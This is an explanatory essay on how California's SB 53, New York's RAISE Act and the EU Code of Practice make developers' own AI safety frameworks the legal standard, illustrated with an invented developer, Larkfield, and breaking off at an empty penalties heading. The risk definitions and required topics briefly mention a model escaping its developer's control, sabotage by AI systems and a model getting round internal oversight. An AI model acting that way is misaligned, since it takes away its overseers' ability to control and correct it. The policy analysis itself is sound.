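# Developer-Written Safety Frameworks as the Legal Benchmark of Compliance

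## What a safety framework is and how it became a legal yardstick

A safety framework is a document that explains how an AI developer assesses and responds to severe risks from its models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping the developer's control. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require the largest developers to have a framework and follow it. In the European Union, developers that sign a Code of Practice make much the same commitment. California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027.

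Laws on dangerous products usually hold a company to a standard set by a legislature, an agency or a technical body. Under these AI laws, authorities judge a developer's conduct largely against the safety framework it wrote itself, so the developer's choices about what to include determine much of what it must do to comply.

### From a threshold to a release decision

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the twelve frameworks published by then. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, such as limits on access or on what a model will answer, and all have some arrangement for accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that require specified safeguards. Most thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research.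 Nine frameworks give conditions for stopping a release, and eight for stopping development altogether.

The thresholds are mostly qualitative. Anthropic's policy, in the version METR compared, set one threshold at a model that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's set one at a model that gave novices "meaningful" help towards a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Each company initially decides what counts as significant or meaningful.

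An invented developer, Larkfield, shows how the parts fit together, with firmer numbers than most real frameworks contain. Larkfield's framework puts its biology threshold at a model that gives a science graduate substantial help in producing a known pathogen. Before each release Larkfield runs a trial. Forty graduates plan a harmless stand-in for the dangerous work, using a web browser and the new model with its refusals switched off. Forty others have only the browser. Virologists mark the plans out of 100, and if the first group's average is more than a quarter above the second's, the model has crossed the threshold. (The refusals are off because the trial should find the most the model can do. Seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison state an aim of this kind.)

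Larkfield's new model, L4, produces averages of 62 and 44. The threshold is a quarter above 44, or 55, so L4 exceeds it and Larkfield must put two safeguards in place. A filter on the public service must block at least 95 per cent of a fixed set of dangerous requests. Larkfield must also move the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy, to a more closely guarded system. A safety committee decides whether to release L4. It may approve the release only after it has seen test results for both safeguards, and the release is delayed if the filter blocks less than the required 95 per cent.

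### From company policy to statute

METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which each company agrees to publish a framework with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The companies promised not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to keep these commitments, but reserved the right to change their approach, giving their reasons publicly, because the science was still evolving.

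No authority could enforce these commitments, and compliance was uneven. Ten of the sixteen original signatories appear in METR's December 2025 list of companies with a published framework; IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai do not. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to an international scientific review, cites a study that found companies had also kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights.

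California's first attempt to legislate, SB 1047, would have held developers to more than their own documents. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have set up a state board to issue guidance and auditing standards. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, it would also have required developers to hire outside auditors and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Because developers would not have controlled that last standard, a company could have fully followed its own protocol and still broken the law.

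Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be as dangerous, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. He accepted the bill's aim, writing in his veto message that "safety protocols must be adopted". He then asked three senior figures from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, to lead a study of how the state should proceed.

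*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), published in June 2025, took no position on any bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Its rationale was that developers know their own technology better than anyone else does, but outsiders must be able to check their claims. Much of the report's case for verification was historical. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company told the public that such projections were uncertain. Tobacco companies confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research but paid for campaigns to cast doubt on them. The report noted that AI companies need not share those motives. It concluded from the tobacco case that transparency is not enough without independent verification, because a company can distort public understanding even when good evidence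 is available.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. In the bill's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature noted that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The law therefore adopted an existing kind of document and attached penalties to it. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the requirements would formalise what it and other leading developers were already doing.

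An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that provision before the final vote. Opinions differ on how much verification remains. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie guide to implementing the law, describes an approach that gives government bodies the power to verify what companies claim. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. The statute supports ARI's view on the narrow question of whether a developer has kept to its framework. The state receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of some risk assessments, and the Attorney General can sue, but the law doesn't assign any official to inspect a developer's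 compliance.

### Three duties, and how they come apart

SB 53's main duties are to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). They apply to large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year.

The content duty is to write and publish a framework that describes how the developer approaches ten listed topics, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks from its own internal use of its models. The adherence duty is to implement that framework and comply with it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, states that the commitments in a framework are legally binding.

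A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, though a statement it made reasonably and in good faith is exempt. Without this ban, a developer could break its framework and report that it had not. Anthropic had argued for a similar rule, saying that lying about compliance should be an explicit violation.

New York's law follows the same pattern but, as Kodama and Chen note, requires more detail in the framework. The EU Code prescribes more of what the framework must contain. For instance, signatories' risk levels must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached. The EU's AI Act imposes fines for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information, rather than a general ban on false public statements.

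Larkfield can satisfy either of the main duties while breaching the other. Suppose its framework covers all ten of California's topics, but the filter for L4 blocks 88 per cent of dangerous requests when the framework requires 95. A rival is about to launch, so the committee approves the release anyway. Larkfield has met the content duty, because its framework is public and complete, but it has breached the adherence duty, even if nobody ever misuses L4. If the framework had required 85 per cent, the same filter would have been good enough. If Larkfield also announces at the release that L4 meets every safeguard in the framework, it commits a separate violation, unless its staff honestly and reasonably believed that the filter had passed.

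In the reverse case, the filter blocks 97 per cent, the weights are in the guarded system and the committee has seen the results, so Larkfield has kept every promise it made. But its framework does not cover how the company's own engineers use L4 before public release, and internal use is one of the ten required topics. Larkfield has therefore breached the content duty. It could probably fix this by adding a few paragraphs, since the law asks for a description of the developer's approach and, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed, does not "prescribe any particular standards".

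### Why lawmakers left the substance to developers

Laws rely on developers' own frameworks partly because developers have the expertise. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the leading AI companies have the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks. To set Larkfield's 95 per cent figure by statute, a legislature would have to know which requests are dangerous and how reliably a filter can catch them, and most people with that knowledge work for the developers.

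The other part is that the science is immature and changing quickly. Bommasani and colleagues called current methods of evaluating models nascent and ad hoc. Other industries have no figure that could readily be borrowed. Aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical limits on risk, but AI frameworks typically have none, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A rule that fits this year's models may be useless for the next generation, while waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed. Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 as a way around that dilemma because it makes companies disclose evidence that could support later, firmer rules. In its letter of support, Anthropic praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

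These are good reasons for caution about detail, but weaker reasons for having no outside standard at all. Bommasani and colleagues cite the building code as one success story. It specifies details as small as the height of a stair, and officials revise it as engineering improves. The comparison is limited because builders have far more experience with stairs than anyone has with frontier AI, but it suggests that the case for developer-written frameworks weakens as the science matures.

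The basic worry is that developers write the test they have to pass. Suppose Larkfield had set its threshold at double the browser group's score instead of a quarter above it. The threshold would then be 88, and L4, which scored 62, would not need the filter or the guarded system. Larkfield could release the model without them, report truthfully that it had followed its framework, and meet all three duties under California law, even though the model would be just as dangerous. A developer could reach this outcome in good faith by resolving honest doubts in its own favour. A law that penalises developers for breaking their commitments also gives them some reason to commit to less.

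ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that companies that might gain from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. It adds that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. That fairly describes SB 53 but is too sweeping for the EU, where the Code sets some minimums of its own. For example, signatories must protect their models at least against insiders and non-state outside attackers.

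Supporters of the Californian approach can answer that publication exposes a lax threshold to critics, customers and competitors, who could not see it before. That is true, but an outsider who reads Larkfield's framework learns where the threshold is, not whether it is in the right place. The voluntary Seoul commitments of 2024 went further on this point than SB 53. Their signatories agreed that they should define their thresholds with input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, whereas SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds but lets it choose them alone.

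## California's SB 53: write a framework, publish it and follow it

SB 53 regulates frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. It needs a safety framework only if it is a large frontier developer, meaning that it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers must still publish some basic facts about each new model and may not make false statements about catastrophic risk.

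The statute, which AGORA reproduces, defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than ordinary speech does. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in property damage, and it must take one of three forms. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. It might also escape the control of its developer or user. A hacker who directs a model through an attack step by step is probably outside the definition, because a human is overseeing the attack. The definition also excludes a model that only repeats information already public in much the same form.

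The definition is broader on causation. It requires only a foreseeable and material risk, while New York's bill at the time required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### What the framework must describe

A large frontier developer's framework must apply to its frontier models and describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics:

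1. using national standards, international standards and industry best practice in the framework
2. setting capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. applying safeguards in response to those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments, and the adequacy of the safeguards, when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
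5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, a class of serious events that the statute defines
9. setting up internal governance to ensure that staff carry out these processes
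10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight.

The list mentions adequacy only once, in the fourth topic, where the developer judges it. No item requires a threshold to be low enough, a test to be sensitive enough or a safeguard to be strong enough. Some items may not require the activity they name. If Larkfield, the invented developer, wrote that it had considered the available national standards and adopted none, and that it preferred to keep its testing in-house, it would arguably have described its approach to both topics.

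Lawmakers understood the bill this way. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the final version, developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. "Whether" suggests that a developer could answer no. In a letter that appears in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor, the bill's sponsors likewise wrote that it "simply requires companies to be transparent about the approaches they are using".

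ARI argues for an extreme version of this reading. It says SB 53 allows a large company to state, in effect, that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. It also says the law does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it discovers in a model already on the market.

ARI's second point is right unless the company's own framework promises a response, but its first goes too far. The statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a page saying that the company does nothing would hardly count as protocols. The second topic also refers to thresholds "used by" the developer, which presupposes that it has some. Courts must interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and one of the legislature's findings calls for "standardized,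 and objective reporting". The Attorney General could reasonably argue that an empty framework does not meet the definition.

That argument would show only that a developer needs some thresholds and some safeguards. It would not rule out Larkfield's looser threshold, set at double the browser group's score, because a lax protocol still counts as a protocol. The legislature seems to have seen the difference. In its last finding, it says that it intends to create more transparency and that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the duties that follow do not include a duty of care.

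It's less clear how specific a framework has to be. In July 2025, the bill required developers to describe the listed matters "in specific detail", according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. These included the tests the developer used and how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments. The committee's amendments added the thresholds, how the developer would decide whether a model had reached them, and what it would do when one had. Auditors would have judged the developer's compliance and whether its document was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about its safety practices, but the legislature later dropped the audit requirement.

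The July bill also set no minimum level of safety, but it required developers to write "in specific detail." Amendments in early September replaced that phrase with the present wording about how a developer approaches each topic. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups thanked the bill's author for changing the level of detail, though they wanted further changes. A court might well treat the deletion as a sign that the legislature did not mean to require specifics.

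According to Ziosi and colleagues, one choice California still faces in implementing the law is how detailed a framework should be. The state has few ways to make that choice binding. The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, can issue regulations recognising federal rules on incident reporting, and the Department of Technology can recommend changes to some of the act's definitions, but neither can issue rules on what a framework must contain. A binding answer would have to come from a court, in a case brought by the Attorney General, or from another statute.

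Developers can write more than the minimum. To meet SB 53, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. It sets out tiers for judging a model's capabilities in these areas and explains how the company protects its model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said that much of this had evolved from practices it had followed for years, so the framework is better evidence of those practices than of what the statute requires.

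### The duty to follow it

A large frontier developer must publish its framework and also "implement" and "comply with" it. When Larkfield writes that it runs a trial with 80 graduates before each release, it satisfies the content duty by describing its approach. Once the framework is in force, Larkfield has to run that trial before each release. If it skipped one, the Attorney General would not need to show that the trial was good science or that skipping it endangered anyone to prove a violation.

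The duty to follow the framework has no exception for honest or trivial mistakes. If Larkfield's framework requires a report to the safety committee ten days before each release and the report arrives a day late, Larkfield has failed to comply. The trade groups asked the legislature to aim enforcement at "material failures to comply" and exclude technical errors in paperwork, but the legislature passed the bill without that change. A court can consider how minor a breach was only when it sets the penalty.

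Much therefore depends on the framework's wording. "We will run the trial before every release" allows no exceptions, whereas "we aim to run the trial before major releases" leaves considerable room for them. Even firm promises can contain vague terms. Larkfield's threshold depends on whether a model gives "substantial help". Its framework attaches a number to that phrase, but many real frameworks do not. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but a framework isn't a contract, and SB 53 has no comparable rule for resolving doubts about what a developer promised. The instruction to interpret the act liberally does not extend to the documents that companies write under it.

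A company may also have more than one document that looks like a framework. Anthropic, for example, has both a compliance framework and a Responsible Scaling Policy, which has set out its approach to extreme risks since 2023. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, whatever its title. A developer with two such documents could argue that only the one it published to satisfy SB 53 is binding, while the Attorney General could reply that both are protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The statute doesn't settle this question. Even if the second document is not binding, falsely claiming to follow it could violate the separate ban on false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

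A developer can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

### Reports on released and internal models

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. It can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

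The contents of the transparency report therefore depend on the developer's framework. Larkfield must summarise its graduate trial for L4 because its framework called for one. A developer whose framework called only for a short automated quiz would report on the quiz. A reader would have to compare the two frameworks to see that the second developer had done much less testing.

A summary can also contain little detail. The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish their reasons for releasing a model, the limitations of their assessments, and an explanation of why the evidence supported the results. It would also have required them to disclose whether the model had reached a threshold and what they had done about it. The final text has none of these requirements. Larkfield would certainly satisfy it by publishing the two averages, 62 and 44, with the threshold of 55.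 It is less clear whether Larkfield could write only that it had run the trial and applied the necessary safeguards, because the law requires a summary of the results but does not specify how much the summary must contain.

Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General demand the unredacted records. SB 53 does not grant that power, so the Attorney General would have to obtain them through ordinary investigation and litigation.

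Transparency reports cover only models that a developer makes available to others. For models it uses internally, a large frontier developer must instead send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risk from that use. It must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the office in writing. These summaries matter because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted.

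The July bill would have made developers publish these internal assessments, but the summaries are now confidential. They are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The trade groups still objected because they thought quarterly reports were unnecessary and feared that criminals or foreign governments might steal them. Officials have few instructions for using the information. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports of critical safety incidents and publish combined figures on them each year, but it does not have to do either for the internal-use summaries.

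The phrase "any assessment" leaves another gap, because a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches risks from internal use, so a company that promises quarterly assessments must carry them out and report them, while a company that promises assessments "where appropriate" may report very little.

### False and misleading statements

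SB 53 prohibits frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks.

The two bans partly overlap. If Larkfield falsely announced that L4 could not help anyone produce a pathogen, it would violate the ban on statements about risk, even if its framework didn't cover the subject. If it falsely claimed to have completed every test in its framework, it would violate the ban on statements about compliance. A false claim that L4's safeguards had reduced its biological risk to the level the framework requires could violate both.

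Neither ban is limited to formal documents, so a statement in an interview, a blog post or a letter to a customer can violate either one. A statement can also mislead without being false. For example, "L4 passed every safety test we ran" would be true but misleading if Larkfield had dropped the one test it expected L4 to fail.

The word "materially" excludes errors that don't matter, but the statute doesn't define it. In other areas of American law, a misstatement is usually material if it would matter to a reasonable person making the relevant decision, such as an investor in a case about company shares. SB 53 has no obvious equivalent to the investor. A hospital buying access to L4, a state official and a member of the public might each care about different facts.

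Some cases are still easy. Reporting 80 graduates when 79 turned up is immaterial, and reporting a trial that never took place is clearly material. A harder case is a filter that blocks 94.6 per cent of dangerous requests when the company reports 95. The difference in safety is tiny, but Larkfield's framework forbids a release below 95 per cent, so the error would decide whether the company was allowed to release the model. A court could reasonably find the error material to a statement about compliance even if it was immaterial to one about risk.

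The September amendments added an exception for statements that were both made in good faith by a developer and reasonable in the circumstances. A manager's statement that the trial took place may not be reasonable if the manager sincerely believed it but never checked. But if the manager knew that there was no trial, the statement was not made in good faith, however plausible it looks.

Readers of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary published after the signing, argued about how much this exception weakens the ban. One guessed that it would be "pretty hard to prove the contrary in court". That would be a serious weakness if the Attorney General always had to prove what someone at the company privately believed, but the exception also requires the statement to be reasonable. The Attorney General can therefore defeat it by showing that the statement was unreasonable,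 and records of what the company knew may be enough to show that. The statute does not settle which side has the burden of proof.

Another reader worried that the ban would encourage companies to avoid the subject of catastrophic risk altogether. The reply was that SB 53 also requires them to publish their frameworks and summaries of their assessments. A large frontier developer that released a model without discussing its assessments would therefore breach the duty to publish a transparency report. But a cautious company could still avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts.

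### The penalty and who can seek it

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty on any of four grounds: failing to publish or send a "compliant document" that the act requires, making a prohibited statement, failing to report a critical safety incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. Because the document must be "compliant", a developer can be penalized for publishing a framework that omits any of the ten required topics. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

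This penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under the act. Other laws may still apply, since SB 53 leaves existing duties and remedies in place.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the clause does not let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a release. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek court orders and damages. It also would have allowed larger penalties where a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The penalty for a first offence could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, that would have meant up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat offence.

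SB 53's maximum penalty was $10 million until the September amendments cut it to $1 million. The July version of the bill also had three tiers of penalties. The lowest was for violations that a developer committed unknowingly and that endangered nobody, such as publishing a report late, and the developer would have had 30 days to fix the problem before any penalty. The middle tier covered knowing violations that created no danger and unknowing ones that did. The highest was for developers that knowingly created a danger of death, serious injury or catastrophic risk.

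The final act replaced the tiers with a single maximum penalty and bases the amount on the violation's "severity", which it doesn't define. It would be natural for a court to consider what the developer knew and how much danger it caused, but the act no longer requires this. The act also dropped the grace period, so in this respect it is harsher on minor offenders. The trade groups asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, and complained that the bill imposed a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". They overstated the risk, since $1 million is the maximum for one violation and the fine for a harmless mistake should be far lower.

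*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law was weakened after the technology industry lobbied against it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the changes were meant to address the concerns of the bill's opponents. Besides cutting the penalty, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The Senate approved the amended bill by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

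Enforcement also takes staff. According to the California Legislature's floor analysis, the state's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight positions at about $2 million a year and said it could not absorb the cost without new funding. The estimate was for a version of the bill before the final amendments, under which developers would have reported incidents to the Attorney General. The department would have to win the current maximum penalty for two violations a year to recover that sum. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reported in December 2026 that Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator were introducing a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks better.

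### A skipped test and a false report

Suppose Larkfield is ready to release L5, the successor to L4. Its framework requires that the graduate trial be run before each release and that the safety committee see the results before it approves the release. Recruiting 80 graduates would take six weeks, so the head of testing gives L5 a multiple-choice biology quiz instead. The committee approves the release without any trial results. Larkfield then states in its transparency report, "We assessed L5 in full accordance with our framework and found it below our biology threshold." The chief executive repeats the sentence in an interview the next day.

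| What Larkfield did | Ground for a penalty | A separate violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped the trial | Failure to comply with the framework | Yes |
| Approved the release without trial results | Failure to comply with the framework | Possibly part of the same failure |
| Reported that it had followed the framework | False statement about compliance | Yes, unless the exception applies |
| Reported that L5 was below the threshold | False or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Possibly not, as it is in the same sentence |
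| Published a report with no account of the required trial | Failure to publish a compliant document | Arguable |
| Repeated the claim in an interview | False statement | Probably, as a new statement |

The safest count is two violations, one for skipping the trial and one for reporting that the framework had been followed, with a maximum penalty of $2 million. If a court accepted every line of the table, there would be six violations and a maximum penalty of $6 million.

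The range is wide because SB 53 sets a penalty "per violation" without defining a violation. The act penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This could count as one violation per release, however many promises the developer broke, or one per broken promise. On the first reading, a developer that skipped a dozen tests would face the same maximum as one that skipped a single test, though a more severe breach could bring a penalty closer to that maximum.

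The text gives a little more guidance on how to count violations that involve statements. The penalty applies to a developer that "makes a statement" in violation of either ban, which suggests counting statements rather than the bans each one violates. The sentence in L5's transparency report would then be one violation, although it is false about compliance and at least misleading about risk. (Larkfield doesn't know that L5 is above the threshold, but it has no trial results to support saying that L5 is below it.) The chief executive's interview would be a second violation. But a court might treat one claim and its repetition as a single course of conduct.

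The charge over the transparency report is the weakest of the six. The report must summarise the assessments that the developer conducted, and Larkfield never conducted the trial. Larkfield could argue that a report describing only the quiz was complete, and that the ban on false statements already covers the lie. The Attorney General could answer that a report does not comply if it contains a false account of how the company followed its framework. The report might stay on Larkfield's website for months, but a claim for a new violation each day would probably fail, because legislatures that want daily penalties usually provide for them expressly and SB 53 does not.

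The number of violations also depends on what Larkfield's staff knew. Suppose the head of testing ticked the box for the trial on a checklist, and the employee who wrote the report relied on it. The employee acted honestly and perhaps reasonably. But the head of testing knew the trial had been skipped, and the ban applies to the company, not to the employee. SB 53 has no rule for deciding whose knowledge counts. If the exception did protect Larkfield, it would remove the violations for false statements but not the one for skipping the trial.

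Larkfield could also have reported truthfully that it had replaced the trial with a quiz, and explained why. That would have avoided the violations for false statements, but Larkfield would still have been liable for breaching its framework, and the report would have given the Attorney General the evidence of the breach.

Unless Larkfield discloses the missing trial, the Attorney General will probably learn of it only if someone else reports it. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they have reasonable cause to report a violation, so a member of the testing team could come forward. If Larkfield had hired an outside firm to run the trial and then cancelled the work, that firm would know just as much, but the September amendments removed contractors from the act's whistleblower protections.

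## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025. The bill required developers to publish a safety framework, but it also banned the release of dangerous models, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the ban and replaced most of the text with language from SB 53, the law California enacted. The amended act applies from 1 January 2027.

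### The ban on dangerous releases

The first version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The ban did not refer to the developer's framework, which the bill called a safety and security protocol. A separate clause required "appropriate safeguards" against the same risk.

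The framework also had to meet an outside standard by describing "reasonable protections and procedures" that, if they worked, would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm. Suppose Larkfield had used the looser biology threshold, double the browser group's score, and released L4 without a filter, as SB 53 would allow. Under the first RAISE Act, the Attorney General could have argued that the threshold was unreasonable and that the release itself was illegal.

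That case would have been hard to win. If a terrorist used L4 to make a pathogen, the harm would have counted against Larkfield only if Larkfield's activities were a substantial factor in it, better design or security could have prevented it, and the terrorist's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities. Larkfield could have replied that mass murder was a possible consequence of releasing L4 but not a probable one.

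Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) discusses the ban under the heading "Strict Liability", which is only half right. The Attorney General would not have had to prove that L4 had hurt anyone or that Larkfield knew it was dangerous. But the word "unreasonable" would have led a court to weigh the risk against Larkfield's precautions, much as courts do in ordinary negligence cases.

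Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise that used much of the California law but kept some of New York's provisions.

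Her complaint has some force against the release ban, because the bill gave Larkfield no way to know in advance how much risk was unreasonable. But courts routinely apply the same word to drivers, doctors and manufacturers, and the legislature could have asked an agency to define it. The amendment created an office with power to make rules, but deleted the standard that the office could have made more specific.

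New York's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, repealed the first version in full. Its findings repeat California's remark about developers "taking due care", but the act, like California's, imposes no duty to take that care.

The ban may have been in effect for about a week. The first version was to take effect 90 days after becoming law. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, so the ninetieth day was 19 March 2026, eight days before she signed the amendment that postponed the start to 2027.

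The two versions also differ in other ways:

| | June 2025 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year |
| Size of the harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
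| Test results | Developer keeps records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Developer publishes summaries |
| Attorney General's access to the framework | Full text on request, except what federal law protects | No express right to the full text |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
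| Court orders | Attorney General may seek them | No provision |

Some changes did not help developers. The final version covers smaller disasters and adds the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. It also omits the "probable consequence" and "substantial factor" tests, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), so Larkfield could no longer exclude the terrorist by calling the attack improbable. But the broader definition now determines what a framework must discuss rather than which models a developer may release.

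### A framework "in detail"

The final RAISE Act lists the same ten topics as California's SB 53, from thresholds to internal use. It requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" them, whereas SB 53 requires one that describes how the developer "approaches" them.

California's legislature removed the phrase "in specific detail" from its bill shortly before passing it. New York's lawmakers started from the finished Californian text and added "in detail", so a court has good reason to think the addition was deliberate. The first version of New York's bill had also required developers to describe their testing procedure in detail.

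Suppose Larkfield's framework said only that the company "assesses biological risk using appropriate expert methods". That might be enough in California, where the question is open, but it would probably fail in New York. There, Larkfield would need to explain that it runs a trial, who takes part, how the virologists mark the plans and what score counts as crossing the threshold. New York's "handles" is also a little firmer than California's "approaches", since it suggests that the developer does something about each topic.

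Neither word sets a minimum level of safety, so Larkfield could satisfy New York by describing its looser threshold in full.

The duty to follow the developer's own document is the same as California's. The June version required a developer to implement its protocol but did not separately require it to comply with it. The amendment therefore made that duty more explicit, but it also removed the main standard that did not depend on the developer's document.

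The final ban on false statements also matches California's, including the exception for statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith. The June version covered only false or materially misleading statements that a developer made "knowingly", in or about documents the act required. Under that version, Larkfield might have escaped liability for a false report if the employee who wrote it had honestly trusted a colleague's checklist. Under the final version, that trust must also be reasonable. The final ban also extends to interviews and blog posts about catastrophic risk. But the June version expressly covered omissions, whereas under the final one the Attorney General must show that what Larkfield left out made its statement misleading.

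### Penalties and enforcement

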